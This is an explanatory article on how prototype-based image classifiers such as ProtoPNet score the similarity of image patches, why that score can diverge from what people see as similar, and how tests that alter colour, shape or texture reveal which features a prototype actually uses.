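# Prototype similarity in neural networks and visual similarity as people see it

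## How prototype networks score similarity and what the transparency claim assumes

A part-prototype network is an image classifier that compares parts of a new image with patches from its training images and shows the closest matches as the explanation for its answer. Some of those matches look wrong to a person. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a green patch from a photograph of a Spotted Catbird scored as highly similar to a differently coloured patch from another species. Tests in the paper traced the score to texture, contrast and shape, and found that hue was unimportant.

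The first network of this kind was ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which Chen, Li and colleagues at Duke University and MIT introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018). They designed it as an alternative to post hoc explanation, in which a separate method tries to explain a trained classifier. ProtoPNet's explanation is part of its calculation. It stores a set of prototypes, each a list of numbers (a feature vector) that stands for some part of a bird or a car, and it classifies a new image only by scoring how close parts of the image come to these prototypes. The network computes this similarity score, but researchers have to measure perceived similarity, which is how alike two patches look to a person, by asking people. The similarity gap is the mismatch between the two, in either direction.

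Most of the research on the gap between prototype similarity and visual similarity as people see it uses bird photographs. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) published 11,788 of them, covering 200 species, in *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)*. They annotated each photograph with 15 part locations, 312 yes-or-no attributes and a box around the bird. The standard split puts 5,994 images in the training set, about 30 per species, and 5,794 in the test set. Chen and colleagues used the boxes to crop the photographs but trained ProtoPNet with the species labels alone, so no annotation determines which parts of the bird its prototypes represent.

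### From photograph to score

The calculation starts with the backbone, a neural network that turns an image into a grid of feature vectors. Chen and colleagues took the convolutional layers of standard image classifiers, already trained on the large ImageNet collection, and added two small layers on top. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid has 7 by 7 positions. Each of the 49 positions has a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version, and the last layer maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. The space of these vectors is called the latent space. The network makes all its comparisons there and does not use the pixels again.

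With ten prototypes for each of 200 species, ProtoPNet holds 2,000 prototypes, each a vector of the same length as those in the grid. For every prototype and every position the network computes d, the squared distance between the two vectors: it subtracts one from the other number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. One photograph yields 98,000 such distances. The network then turns each into a similarity score:

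score = log((d + 1) / (d + e))

Here log is the natural logarithm and e is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. The table shows the formula's results for e = 0.0001. Its last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) difference between corresponding numbers in the two vectors, assuming each vector has 128 numbers.

| Squared distance d | Similarity score | Typical difference per number |
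|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.28 |

Only vectors that nearly coincide score high. If corresponding numbers differ by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score drops to 0.7. The reason is clearer in an almost identical version of the formula, log(1/(d + e) + 1), which *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) adopted to reduce rounding errors. When d is small, the fraction is large, and each tenfold cut in d adds about 2.3 points until d is so small that e limits the score. When d is large, the fraction is close to zero, and so is the score. The maximum score depends on e. With e at 0.000001, the value used in that paper, a perfect match would score 13.8 instead of 9.2, while the score at d = 0.01 would hardly change.

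In an example from a real network, Chen and colleagues report that a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 for its best match to a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for its best match to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. Taking e as 0.0001 again, the squared distances are about 0.02 and 0.31, so the second is some sixteen times larger. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), who trained their own ProtoPNets, describe a score of 4 or more as very high in practice.

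Each prototype now has 49 scores, one per position, and the network keeps only the largest. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) illustrates this step with a toy classifier for two kinds of penguin. Its grid has four positions, so the scores form a table with four rows and a column for each prototype. A prototype for the beak of a royal penguin reaches 8 in the row for the bottom-right corner. The network keeps the highest value in each column. A closest patch always exists, even in a photograph where the bird has turned its head away, so every prototype receives some score from every image, and only the size of that score can indicate whether the beak is there.

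The final layer multiplies each prototype's score by a weight for each species and sums the results, and the network predicts the species with the highest total. The weights start at 1 between a prototype and its own species and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. A later stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the prediction depends less on what the bird fails to resemble. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against one prototype and its wing scored 4.392 against another. At a weight of 1, the two would contribute 10.9 points to that species. Because the score climbs so steeply as d approaches zero, a few near-exact matches can dominate the total. A perfect match scores nearly four times as much as a match at d = 0.1 and thirteen times as much as one at d = 1.

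Several later networks, including TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet, replace this distance with a cosine score, which measures the angle between two vectors (surveyed by Soria, Grastien and colleagues in *Beyond L2*, 2026). Moffett, Willard and colleagues found in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* that this change makes ProtoPNet much less sensitive to its training settings. But the network still compares feature vectors in the latent space.

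### Projection gives each prototype a picture

Training has three stages. In the first, the backbone and the prototypes are trained together. The loss function penalises wrong answers and has two further terms that shape the latent space. A cluster cost draws at least one patch of every training image towards a prototype of its own species, and a separation cost keeps patches away from the prototypes of other species. At the end of this stage, a prototype is a point in the latent space that need not coincide with any patch of any photograph, so there is no image of it to show a user.

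Projection solves that problem. The network searches all the training images of the prototype's species for the feature vector nearest to the prototype, then replaces the prototype with that vector. With about 30 photographs per species and 49 vectors in each, the search covers roughly 1,470 candidates. Each prototype is then the feature vector of a real patch, so the display can show that patch. An earlier prototype network needed a separate decoder to draw its prototypes, and Chen and colleagues note that the drawings were not realistic when the network was used on natural photographs. After projection, the third stage readjusts the weights of the final layer.

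Moving 2,000 prototypes at once could damage the classifier, but Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that limits the damage. It assumes, among other things, that projection moves each prototype only a short way compared with its distance from the image's nearest patch. Under those assumptions, the total for the correct species can fall, and the total for a wrong species can rise, by at most m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per species and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how far the prototypes may move. For ten prototypes the bound is between 6.9 and 8.1 points, so an image keeps its label if the totals for the top two species were at least 14 to 16 points apart before projection, depending on δ. The theorem covers only the labels and does not address what the patches look like.

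Projection gives each prototype a picture, which is exact for the one patch it came from, where d is 0 and the score is at its maximum. When a patch in a new photograph scores 4.6, its vector is only close to the stored one, and the display puts the two patches side by side. But d is a single sum over 128 or more squared differences, so it can't show that, for example, the colour matched and the outline didn't. The individual numbers in the vectors aren't labelled as visual features either.

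Nauta and colleagues call this problem prototype ambiguity, meaning that a displayed patch does not show which of its properties the network uses. In their example, a prototype of a white pelican is matched to another white pelican. The prototype might respond to the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's shape, and the picture shows all three. A person who guesses wrong will mispredict what the network does with a white bird that has a short beak. This reduces simulatability, a person's ability to predict a model's output from the input and the explanation, which Nauta and colleagues count among the things an interpretable model should offer. Where in the image the match lies is a separate question from why the patches match. Carmichael and colleagues argue that the displayed box can mislead about the location, because in most of these networks a single grid vector depends on every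 pixel of the photograph.

### What the original claim says

Chen and colleagues wanted to define a form of interpretability that "agrees with the way humans describe their own thinking in classification tasks". A birdwatcher points to the wing bars, and a radiologist compares a suspected tumour with typical ones. Similarly, ProtoPNet highlights a patch of the image and shows the training patch it resembles. They call the network interpretable in the sense that "it has a transparent reasoning process when making predictions". ProtoPNet lost little accuracy on cropped bird photographs. It scored at most 3.5 percentage points below the same backbone without prototypes, and slightly above it with two of the six backbones.

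Much of the transparency claim is true of the design. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of the field, divides the case for ProtoPNet's interpretability into three parts: the final layer is simple and linear, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes are supposed to reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. Anyone can check the first two by reading the architecture, and can use the 2,000 scores and the weights to redo the sum by hand and arrive at the same species. The third is an empirical question that reading the architecture cannot settle.

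The claim also assumes that patches with similar vectors look similar to a person. Chen and colleagues correctly infer from the formula that a high score means a small distance in the latent space. They then say that the input image must contain a patch with "a similar concept to what the j-th prototype represents". This would follow only if the backbone placed patches close together when, and because, they share something a person would recognise as a concept.

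Chen and colleagues did have evidence for this step. When they looked up the patches nearest to a given prototype, they found heads of black-footed albatrosses around one, yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers around another and gulls' feet around a third, and they report that the nearest patches generally share one meaning. Where the nearest patches came from a mixture of species, the prototype usually showed background, and they could remove such prototypes automatically. This is a reasonable first check, and it makes arbitrary matches unlikely. But a set of albatross heads shares colour, outline, plumage texture and often the light at sea, so finding them together does not show which of these made them similar to the prototype. Chen and colleagues also chose not to measure how interpretable individual prototypes are, because the labelled dataset then available for such tests did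 not suit fine-grained categories like bird species.

### The two-way condition

Hoffmann and colleagues at ETH Zurich made the unstated step explicit. For ProtoPNet's reasoning to be interpretable, they argue, the network must rate two image patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a person.

Hoffmann and colleagues start from how people use such explanations. A user compares the prototype's picture with the matched patch and is supposed to see why the network gave its answer. Between two people this works because both find the parts alike for the same reasons; without that shared understanding, pointing at a pair of patches conveys little. If the network matches patches on a different basis than the user does, the user would have to read the feature vectors to follow the decision. Those vectors are the output of a convolutional network, which prototypes were meant to spare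 people from reading. Hoffmann and colleagues also require an explanation to be credible, and they see no value in a simple description that does not match the model's internal reasoning.

The condition has two parts. The first is that patches the network scores as highly similar also look alike to people. The catbird match violates this, since its score is high but the colours plainly differ. The user is shown the two dissimilar patches as a match, and with birds most people will notice the problem. Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medical images, where a user may not know what a sensible match looks like and could mistake an odd one for a discovery.

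The other promise is that two patches that look alike to a person will receive a high similarity score. It fails when patches that a person can barely tell apart receive very different scores, as Hoffmann and colleagues found when they removed faint compression artifacts, the small distortions left by formats such as JPEG. This failure is harder to catch because the display shows only the strongest matches, so the user doesn't see a match that the network wrongly scored low.

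The condition is stricter than anything Chen and colleagues wrote down, and its fairness is disputable. In one respect it is also looser than the argument behind it, because it checks only whether the network's score matches a person's judgment of similarity, while the argument is about the reasons for each. The two pelicans meet the condition because the network scores them as similar and a person also judges them similar, but the person may be thinking of the white neck while the score depends on the shape of the beak.

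## Why a network's similarity can differ from a person's

### Similar in what respect?

A person and a network can disagree about which patches are similar without either being wrong. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar means little until someone says in what respect. Any two things share some property, so if one shared property were enough, everything would be similar to everything else. Counting shared properties doesn't solve the problem. If a property is simply a class of things, then in a world of three birds, any two of them share exactly two classes, the pair and the trio. Every pair is therefore equally similar, and the same is true in larger worlds.

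To judge which things are most alike, we have to count some properties as more important than others, and their importance changes with the person and the purpose. Goodman gives the example of an airport check-in, where a spectator may notice the bags' shape, size and colour, while the pilot is more concerned with their weight and the passenger with their destination.

Goodman concluded that philosophers should not rely on similarity. The psychologist Amos Tversky, in *Features of Similarity* (1977), instead wrote importance into a formula. Tversky's contrast model treats each object as a set of features. If object a has the features A and object b has the features B, the similarity of a to b is

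S(a, b) = θ · f(A ∩ B) − α · f(A − B) − β · f(B − A)

The three terms cover the features that a and b share, those that only a has, and those that only b has. In the simplest version, f adds up the weights of the features in a set. The constants θ, α and β determine how much shared features count compared with unshared ones.

The model predicts similarity ratings better when its features are weighted. Tversky asked 48 people to rate the similarity of 12 vehicles in pairs and another 40 to list the features of each vehicle. A prediction based on the number of shared and unshared features correlated with the ratings at 0.72. Giving more weight to features that more people had listed raised the correlation to 0.87.

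A made-up example with birds shows how the weights can reverse a judgment. Suppose we compare two new patches with a prototype that shows a yellow head with a short beak and streaked plumage. If θ is 1 and α and β are both a half, the similarity is the total weight of the properties on which a patch agrees with the prototype, minus the total weight of those on which it differs.

| Weights of colour, beak and plumage | Yellow head, long beak, smooth plumage | Grey head, short beak, streaked plumage |
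|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1 | 3 | −3 |
| 1, 3, 5 | −7 | 7 |

Someone who judges similarity mainly by colour will choose the yellow head. A network with the weights in the bottom row would present the grey head as the match, although it compared the same three properties. The display doesn't show the weights, so a viewer will probably assume their own.

ProtoPNet's distance counts every number in the feature vector equally, with no explicit weights for visual properties. A property's weight therefore depends on how far the backbone moves the vector when that property changes. Suppose a new patch differs from the prototype only in hue, and the difference shifts ten of the numbers by 0.01 each. The squared distance is then 0.001, and the similarity score falls from 9.2 to 6.8 (with the constant e at 0.0001). If a difference in plumage instead shifts ten numbers by 0.1 each, the squared distance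 is 0.1 and the score falls from 9.2 to 2.4. Researchers can estimate these weights with importance scores, which record how much the similarity score drops when they alter one visual feature.

People also weight features differently depending on the alternatives they see. Tversky asked which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Similarly, when people were asked which of three drawn faces was most like a neutral one, 42% chose a certain smiling face when another option was also smiling, and 80% chose it when a frowning face replaced that other option. Tversky proposed that people group the items they see and give more weight to the features that define the groups. A ProtoPNet score depends only on the two vectors being compared,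 so the other patches on the screen don't affect it.

Distance is also the same in both directions, but people's similarity judgments sometimes depend on which item comes first. Of 69 people, 66 preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China, and 3 preferred the reverse. People also rated 21 pairs of countries as more similar, on average, when the less prominent country came first. But Tversky accepts symmetry as a useful approximation in many settings, and for two patches of plumage the order probably matters much less than the weights.

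### Where a network's weights come from

ProtoPNet learns only from species labels, so any pattern that separates the species can lower its loss, whether or not people notice it. A faint difference in plumage texture can help as much as a red crown. The background could also help if one photographer took most of the pictures of one species and favored a particular setting. A property that doesn't help separate species doesn't lower the loss, so training can shrink its effect on the feature vector, even if people find it striking.

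The cluster and separation costs can increase the difference between the network's similarity and a person's. The cluster cost applies to every photograph of a species, even if its males and females look quite different. With ten prototypes per species, the network could learn separate ones for each sex, but the loss does not require it. The separation cost applies even when the birds of two species look alike. Training can therefore lower the loss by bringing a bright male and a drab female close together in the latent space, and by moving apart two sparrow heads that a beginner could not distinguish.

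Training on ImageNet's labels does little to make a network learn overall shape, because local detail is enough to predict many of them. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared a standard network, ResNet-50, with a version that could use only squares of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show the outline of most objects. The correct label was among the restricted network's five highest-ranked labels for 70.0% of the test images, against 92.9% for the standard network. Geirhos and colleagues then gave every photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, which removed the original textures but mostly kept the shapes. After training on these pictures, the restricted network's top-five accuracy on them was only 10.0%, while the standard network's was 79.0%.

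A bird classifier may still weight features as a birdwatcher does, because species differ in ways that people can see, and many of the features that separate them will be familiar from field guides. But any such agreement is a by-product of the labels, so researchers have to measure it.

A more human formula for similarity would not be enough either. Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025), in *Tversky Neural Networks*, built a network layer that computes Tversky's contrast model, with features, prototypes and the constants θ, α and β all learned in training. They replaced the last layer of ResNet-50 with it and tested the network on NABirds, another collection of bird photographs. With the rest of the network frozen, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 44.9%. When the whole pretrained network was trained further, accuracy hardly changed (83.6% and 83.7%). Unlike a distance, the layer can represent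 asymmetric judgments. But it learned its weights from the species labels too, and the bird experiment measured accuracy, not agreement with people's similarity judgments.

### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

A similarity computed from learned vectors can also depend on arbitrary details of training. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved this for a simple kind of recommender model. The model learns a vector for each user and each item. It predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors, which is found by multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the results. People often compare the item vectors by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them.

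If two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), the vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Multiplying the first number of every item vector by 3 and dividing the first number of every user vector by 3 leaves every dot product unchanged, so the model makes exactly the same predictions. But the item vectors are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Dividing the items' first number by 3 and multiplying the users' by 3 would give −0.8.

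With one common way of penalising large values during training, every such rescaling is an equally good solution. Steck and colleagues derive an extreme case in which each item has zero similarity to every other item. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and found that even moderate rescalings gave very different results for which items were alike. Under another common penalty, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which leave cosines unchanged. They say it is still an open question whether that solution gives the best measure of similarity in meaning.

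The proofs cover only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, because training these networks combines several penalties that may scale each layer differently. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the more general point that an invertible linear transformation preserves the information in a set of vectors but can change the similarities between them.

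Bouhsine (2026) responds in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the fault lies in how people use the measure. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, rescaling its numbers would generally break that constraint, so the freedom to rescale disappears. The proof overlooks some special arrangements of vectors, but the result holds for vectors in general position. Normalising the vectors only after training doesn't help, because the accidental scaling has already affected their angles. Bouhsine accepts that the problem is real for many deep networks, and recommends comparing vectors only with a measure they were trained for. Steck and colleagues also list training with cosine similarity as one remedy.

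Most prototype networks follow that advice. Stretching one dimension of ProtoPNet's latent space, for both patches and prototypes, would change the distances and therefore the species totals, so the loss depends on the scaling. The same is true of networks that use a cosine score in training. The proof by Steck and colleagues would be more relevant to a network that took vectors from a frozen backbone and compared them by cosine when the backbone had been trained without it. ProtoPNet's scaling is not arbitrary, but it is determined by how well it helps the network tell species apart.

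### Shape and texture

Most comparisons between networks and people test general vision networks rather than prototype networks, and they usually show whole objects instead of patches. They are still evidence about the features ProtoPNet starts with, because its backbone is initially a general vision network, though training on birds then changes it.

The best-known result comes from Geirhos and colleagues, whose 2018 experiments used 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 categories. The instructions did not favour shape or texture. When people chose either the shape's category or the texture's, they chose the shape's 95.9% of the time. For the four networks tested, the figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50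 and 17.2% for VGG-16, which Chen and colleagues also used as a backbone for ProtoPNet.

This preference for texture was not fixed by the architecture. After training on photographs repainted in random styles, ResNet-50 chose the shape's category 81% of the time. The experiment shows only which cue prevails when shape and texture conflict, so a network that chooses the elephant may still make considerable use of the cat's outline.

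Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture or colour in images and measured how much people and networks depended on each. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Newer training methods and architectures, including vision transformers, can greatly reduce this reliance.

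The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues used "shape" to mean the contours of the whole object, and they noted that a texture can contain small shapes, as when many bottles stand side by side. A network that relies on small contours could therefore choose the elephant in their test and still count as shape-based for Burgert and colleagues. In both accounts, the older networks depend on local structure more than people do. The later paper's comparison of fields may be more useful for prototypes. Networks for everyday photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images on texture. Networks therefore have no general bias from which one could infer what a bird or tumour prototype responds to.

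### Measuring what people see as similar

Researchers measure perceived similarity in several ways. Some, like Tversky, ask people to rate it on a scale. In a two-alternative choice, a participant sees a reference image and picks which of two others is closer to it. The NIGHTS dataset consists of such choices between variations of an image, so it mostly captures fine visual differences. In an odd-one-out task, a participant sees three images and picks the one that fits least. Researchers have collected 1.46 million odd-one-out choices for the 1,854 kinds of object in the THINGS project. The similarity of two objects is the chance that people would pick the third object as the odd one out, averaged over every possible third object.

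People's similarity judgments can depend on how the question is asked. Tversky asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar and another group which was more different. Most people in both groups chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, with 67% calling them the more similar pair and 70% the more different. The Germanies were better known, so people could think of more features they shared and more they didn't. Goodman went further and argued that laboratory comparisons create a measure of similarity rather than reflect an existing one. That probably goes too far for patches of plumage compared under fixed conditions, but it is a reason to check what question any figure for "human similarity" is based on.

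ProtoPNet compares feature vectors, but no step in its training adjusts the comparison to human judgments. Some image metrics also compare a network's features, but with weights fitted at least partly to such judgments. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes two images through a network already trained on another task. It normalises the feature vectors at several layers, subtracts them position by position, multiplies the differences by learned weights, squares them and adds them up. The weights are learned from people's choices of which of two images looks more like a reference image. DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) uses the average activation in each feature map to compare texture and the correlation between corresponding maps to compare structure, so it can treat two patches of grass as alike even when the blades don't line up. Its weights are partly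 fitted to people's ratings of image quality.

Such an adjustment can make a large difference. People's odd-one-out choices for THINGS are well described by 49 interpretable dimensions, such as whether an object is an animal. Linear regressions can predict an image's position on these dimensions from a network's activations, and the predicted positions give a similarity for any two images. For the best single network, these similarities had a correlation of 0.89 with those derived from people's choices. For new photographs, the best correlation was 0.86. The regression method worked better than more direct comparisons of the activations in 52 of the 53 networks tested. The networks carried much of the information that people use, but the distances between their activations weighted it differently.

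The predictions were much worse for sets that contained only animals, only cars, only fruit, only furniture or only vegetables, where the highest correlation was 0.54. The regressions were trained on comparisons across very different objects, so this doesn't prove that the networks lacked the finer information. But a bird classifier deals only with birds, so the good results for mixed sets are weak evidence that its distances match the way people compare two warblers.

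Researchers can also retrain the network itself instead of adding a regression afterwards. In 2025, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned large general-purpose networks to match human similarity judgments. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, used three of these adjusted networks and their original versions to test how much context matters. Their data came from people who had seen a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. The researchers grouped the two chosen images with one the person had not chosen, then had a model predict the odd one out, using the central image as context.

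In one example, the central image showed a deer, and the three images around it showed a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. People left out the canoe, but a model without the central image grouped the two vehicles and left out the dog. A model that used the deer to reweight the features made the same choice as the people. Across the data, adding context raised accuracy by up to 15%, and it helped the adjusted networks as well as the originals. Part of this gain comes from the design of Born and colleagues' task, because participants compared each image with the central one, and a model without that image lacked what they were asked about. Still, the result shows a limit of any fixed set of weights, including one fitted to people's judgments.

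Even when a network's similarity judgments match people's, that also doesn't guarantee that people understand its features. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested six vision transformers with 377 participants. They used sparse autoencoders to break each network's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, with the relevant regions marked, then clicked where they thought it would appear in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance, they scored 86 for a network trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose networks of similar size. Other participants described the features in words, and the labelled-image network again did better.

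People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose network, even though it had the lowest score on the clicking task, so their confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a feature. Networks that agreed better with people on the broad similarity comparisons in THINGS also tended to have more understandable features, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for the clicking task. Colin and colleagues found no significant relationship for the fine distinctions in NIGHTS. Both findings are tentative because they cover only six networks. Participants also judged individual features instead of the matches between patches that a prototype network displays.

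## Tests that change one visual feature at a time

To find out why a network matches two patches, a researcher can change one property of the new photograph and compute the similarity score again. If a yellow head scores just as high after being recoloured blue, the yellow can't have contributed much to the match. Nauta and colleagues automated this test for every prototype. They published the method in 2020 and revised it in March 2021, and some of the results differ between the two versions.

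### Five altered copies of each photograph

The method tests properties that matter to people. Nauta and colleagues started from a data-visualisation ranking of the ways marks on a page can differ. They dropped position, size and angle because convolutional networks are supposed to tolerate such changes, especially after training on rotated and distorted images. They tested contrast instead of overall brightness because human vision is more sensitive to contrast. They also added texture, which neuroscientists had found important for recognising natural objects. The method makes five altered copies of each photograph.

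| Feature | How the method alters the photograph |
|---|---|
| Contrast | Blends every pixel with the photograph's average grey |
| Saturation | Blends the photograph with a greyscale copy of itself |
| Hue | Turns every colour by the same angle around the colour wheel |
| Shape | Warps the picture along a sine wave, so that straight edges become wavy |
| Texture | Applies a denoising filter (non-local means) that smooths fine plumage patterns and mostly keeps the outlines |

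The first version changed shape more crudely, by dividing the photograph into 25 horizontal stripes and shifting the upper part of each by 5 to 10 pixels, alternately left and right. This broke up small contours and left the bird as a whole recognisable, but it also created jagged edges that no real bird has and that a smooth warp avoids.

The omissions are open to question. Nauta and colleagues themselves cite evidence that image classifiers can be sensitive to an object's position and size. The human eye's tolerance of changes in brightness is no reason to expect a network to tolerate them too.

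### From a drop in the score to an importance score

For one photograph, one prototype and one feature, the local importance score is a subtraction:

local importance = g − ĝ

Here g is the similarity score of the original photograph and ĝ is the score of the altered copy. If a head scores 4.6 against a prototype before the hue change and 3.1 after it, hue has a local importance of 1.5 for that match.

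The revised version finds the grid position where the original photograph best matches the prototype, and takes both scores at that position. ProtoPNet normally keeps the highest of its 49 scores, which for the altered copy could come from a different part of the bird, and the subtraction would then compare two different patches. The network's actual score for the altered photograph may therefore be higher than ĝ, the altered copy's score at the fixed position, but never lower. This makes the importance score better at explaining the original match than at predicting how the network would score a bird that really had the other colour.

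A negative score means that the alteration made the patch more similar to the prototype. The first version labelled a feature important if its score was above zero and unimportant if it was below, which can be misleading. Suppose a prototype shows yellow feathers and the network depends heavily on hue, so a blue patch matches it poorly. The first version's hue change replaced every hue with its opposite, which turns the blue patch yellow and makes it more similar to the prototype. Hue then gets a large negative score and the label "unimportant", although the difference in hue caused the poor match. This is less of a problem for strong matches, because if the network depends on hue, the hues in a strong match usually agree already.

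With 2,000 prototypes and five features, each photograph has 10,000 local scores, far too many for anyone to read. Nauta and colleagues therefore also compute a global importance score, which summarises one feature's effect on one prototype across all the training photographs. In the first version this was the plain average of the local scores. The revised version gives more weight to photographs that resemble the prototype:

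global importance = sum of (g × local importance) / sum of g

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the difference.

| Photograph | Similarity score g | Drop after the hue change | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 4.2 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

The weighted score is 2.6 / 4.2, or 0.62, while the plain average is 1.0 / 3, or 0.33. Photograph C hardly resembles the prototype, so its similarity can barely fall, however the network uses hue. The plain average still gives photograph C a third of the weight, treating it as evidence that hue is unimportant.

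In the real data the imbalance is much greater, because only about 30 of the 5,994 training photographs show the prototype's own species. Suppose each of these 30 scores 4 and loses 1 point after the hue change, while each of the others scores 0.1 and loses nothing. The plain average is then 0.005, which would suggest that hue has no effect. The weighted score is 0.17, over thirty times higher but still far below the 1 point that the good matches lose, because the thousands of poor matches together outweigh them. A global score is therefore useful mainly for comparing prototypes, and its absolute size is hard to interpret.

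ProtoPNet's logarithm creates a related problem for the local scores. A change might move a patch's vector a distance of 0.1 directly away from the prototype. If the patch started at a distance of 0.1 (d = 0.01), its score falls from 4.6 to 3.3. If it started at a distance of 1, its score falls only from 0.69 to 0.60. The vector moves the same distance in both cases, yet the importance scores differ by a factor of 15. In this respect, local scores are comparable across features of the same match, but not between a strong match and a weak one.

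### Prototypes that mislead the viewer

Nauta and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes and a DenseNet-121 backbone on the cropped bird photographs, then applied the method to it. The network classified 78.3% of the test photographs correctly in the revised version and 77.4% in the first version, compared with the 80.2% that Chen and colleagues had reported for this backbone. The lower accuracy isn't a serious problem for a test of the method, but the findings describe only one network.

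The scores often agree with what a person would guess from the picture. Hue, the contrast between the white belly and the black feathers, and the shape of the white stripes on the plumage were among the important features for a photograph of a lazuli bunting, a small songbird with a bright blue head. Another prototype depended on hue, contrast and saturation, while shape and texture made no difference.

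Some prototypes are misleading. One shows a bird's webbed feet, and a viewer would probably assume that the network responds to their shape, but the importance scores indicate that it responds to their red colour. Another shows a red eye, and a viewer would expect the colour to matter, but the prototype responds to the stripes around the eye. Someone who trusted these two pictures would expect a high score for grey webbed feet and for any bird with a red eye, and would probably be wrong about both.

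The spotted catbird is the best-supported case because Nauta and colleagues checked it in a second way. They looked for test photographs of other species that scored high against this green, speckled prototype. The patches they found had dots that stood out against their background, but weren't all green. This check doesn't depend on the five alterations, so it would have exposed a result that they had produced by accident. It covers only one prototype, though, and the researchers judged by eye what the patches had in common.

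In both versions, hue is unimportant for the catbird prototype, but the first lists saturation among the important features and the revised one lists shape instead. The two networks had different accuracies, so the prototype may not be exactly the same in both. Still, the finding that hue didn't matter seems more secure than the list of important features.

In the revised version, the importance of hue, shape and texture varies most across all prototypes, while the importance of saturation and contrast varies little. Some prototypes therefore depend heavily on hue and others hardly at all. In the first version, the importance of texture varied little. Nauta and colleagues changed the averaging, the patch rule and the strength of the denoising filter between the versions, any of which could have affected the result.

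### Duplicate prototypes

The scores can also show whether any of a species' ten prototypes are redundant. In the first version, 82 of the 2,000 prototypes were exact copies of another prototype. Two prototypes that lie close together after training can have the same nearest training patch, in which case projection makes them identical. If both keep a weight of about 1 in the final layer, the species receives the points for that patch twice, and the display shows one piece of evidence as two.

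To look for near-duplicates, Nauta and colleagues compared all 9,000 pairs of prototypes that belong to the same species. They treated each prototype's five global scores as a vector and measured the distance between the two vectors in each pair. The distance averaged 0.119 across all pairs and 0.013 across the 194 pairs whose prototypes lay less than 0.15 apart in the latent space. Nauta and colleagues concluded that prototypes that look alike usually depend on the same features, so ProtoPNet has redundant prototypes beyond the exact copies.

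The evidence for redundancy is good, but the claim about visual similarity is weaker. Nauta and colleagues counted two prototypes as visually similar if their vectors were close, and no participants judged the pictures. This assumes that distance in the latent space matches human judgment, which the catbird example calls into question. The result is also almost mathematically guaranteed. If two prototypes are 0.15 apart, their distances to any patch can differ by at most 0.15, so both will usually respond to an altered photograph in nearly the same way. The individual examples are more informative. In one group of three prototypes that show a similar part of the same bird, one depended on different features from the other two, even though a viewer would probably have thought all three showed the same thing.

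### How strong should each change be?

An importance score depends on how the network reacts to a feature and on how much the researcher changed it. Comparing a slight blur with a strong warp would make any network look dependent on shape. There is no natural way to match an amount of blur to an amount of warping.

In the revised version, Nauta and colleagues adjusted the five changes until each moved the photographs equally far in the latent space, by a mean distance of 0.0002, so that no feature could dominate the results just because its alteration was drastic. But the adjustment also removes any overall difference between the features. If a network barely responds to hue, the researcher has to change the hue much more to move its vectors by 0.0002 than for a network that is sensitive to it, and hue then appears about as important as every other feature. The scores can therefore show that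 one prototype depends on hue more than another does, but not that the network as a whole relies on shape more than on saturation.

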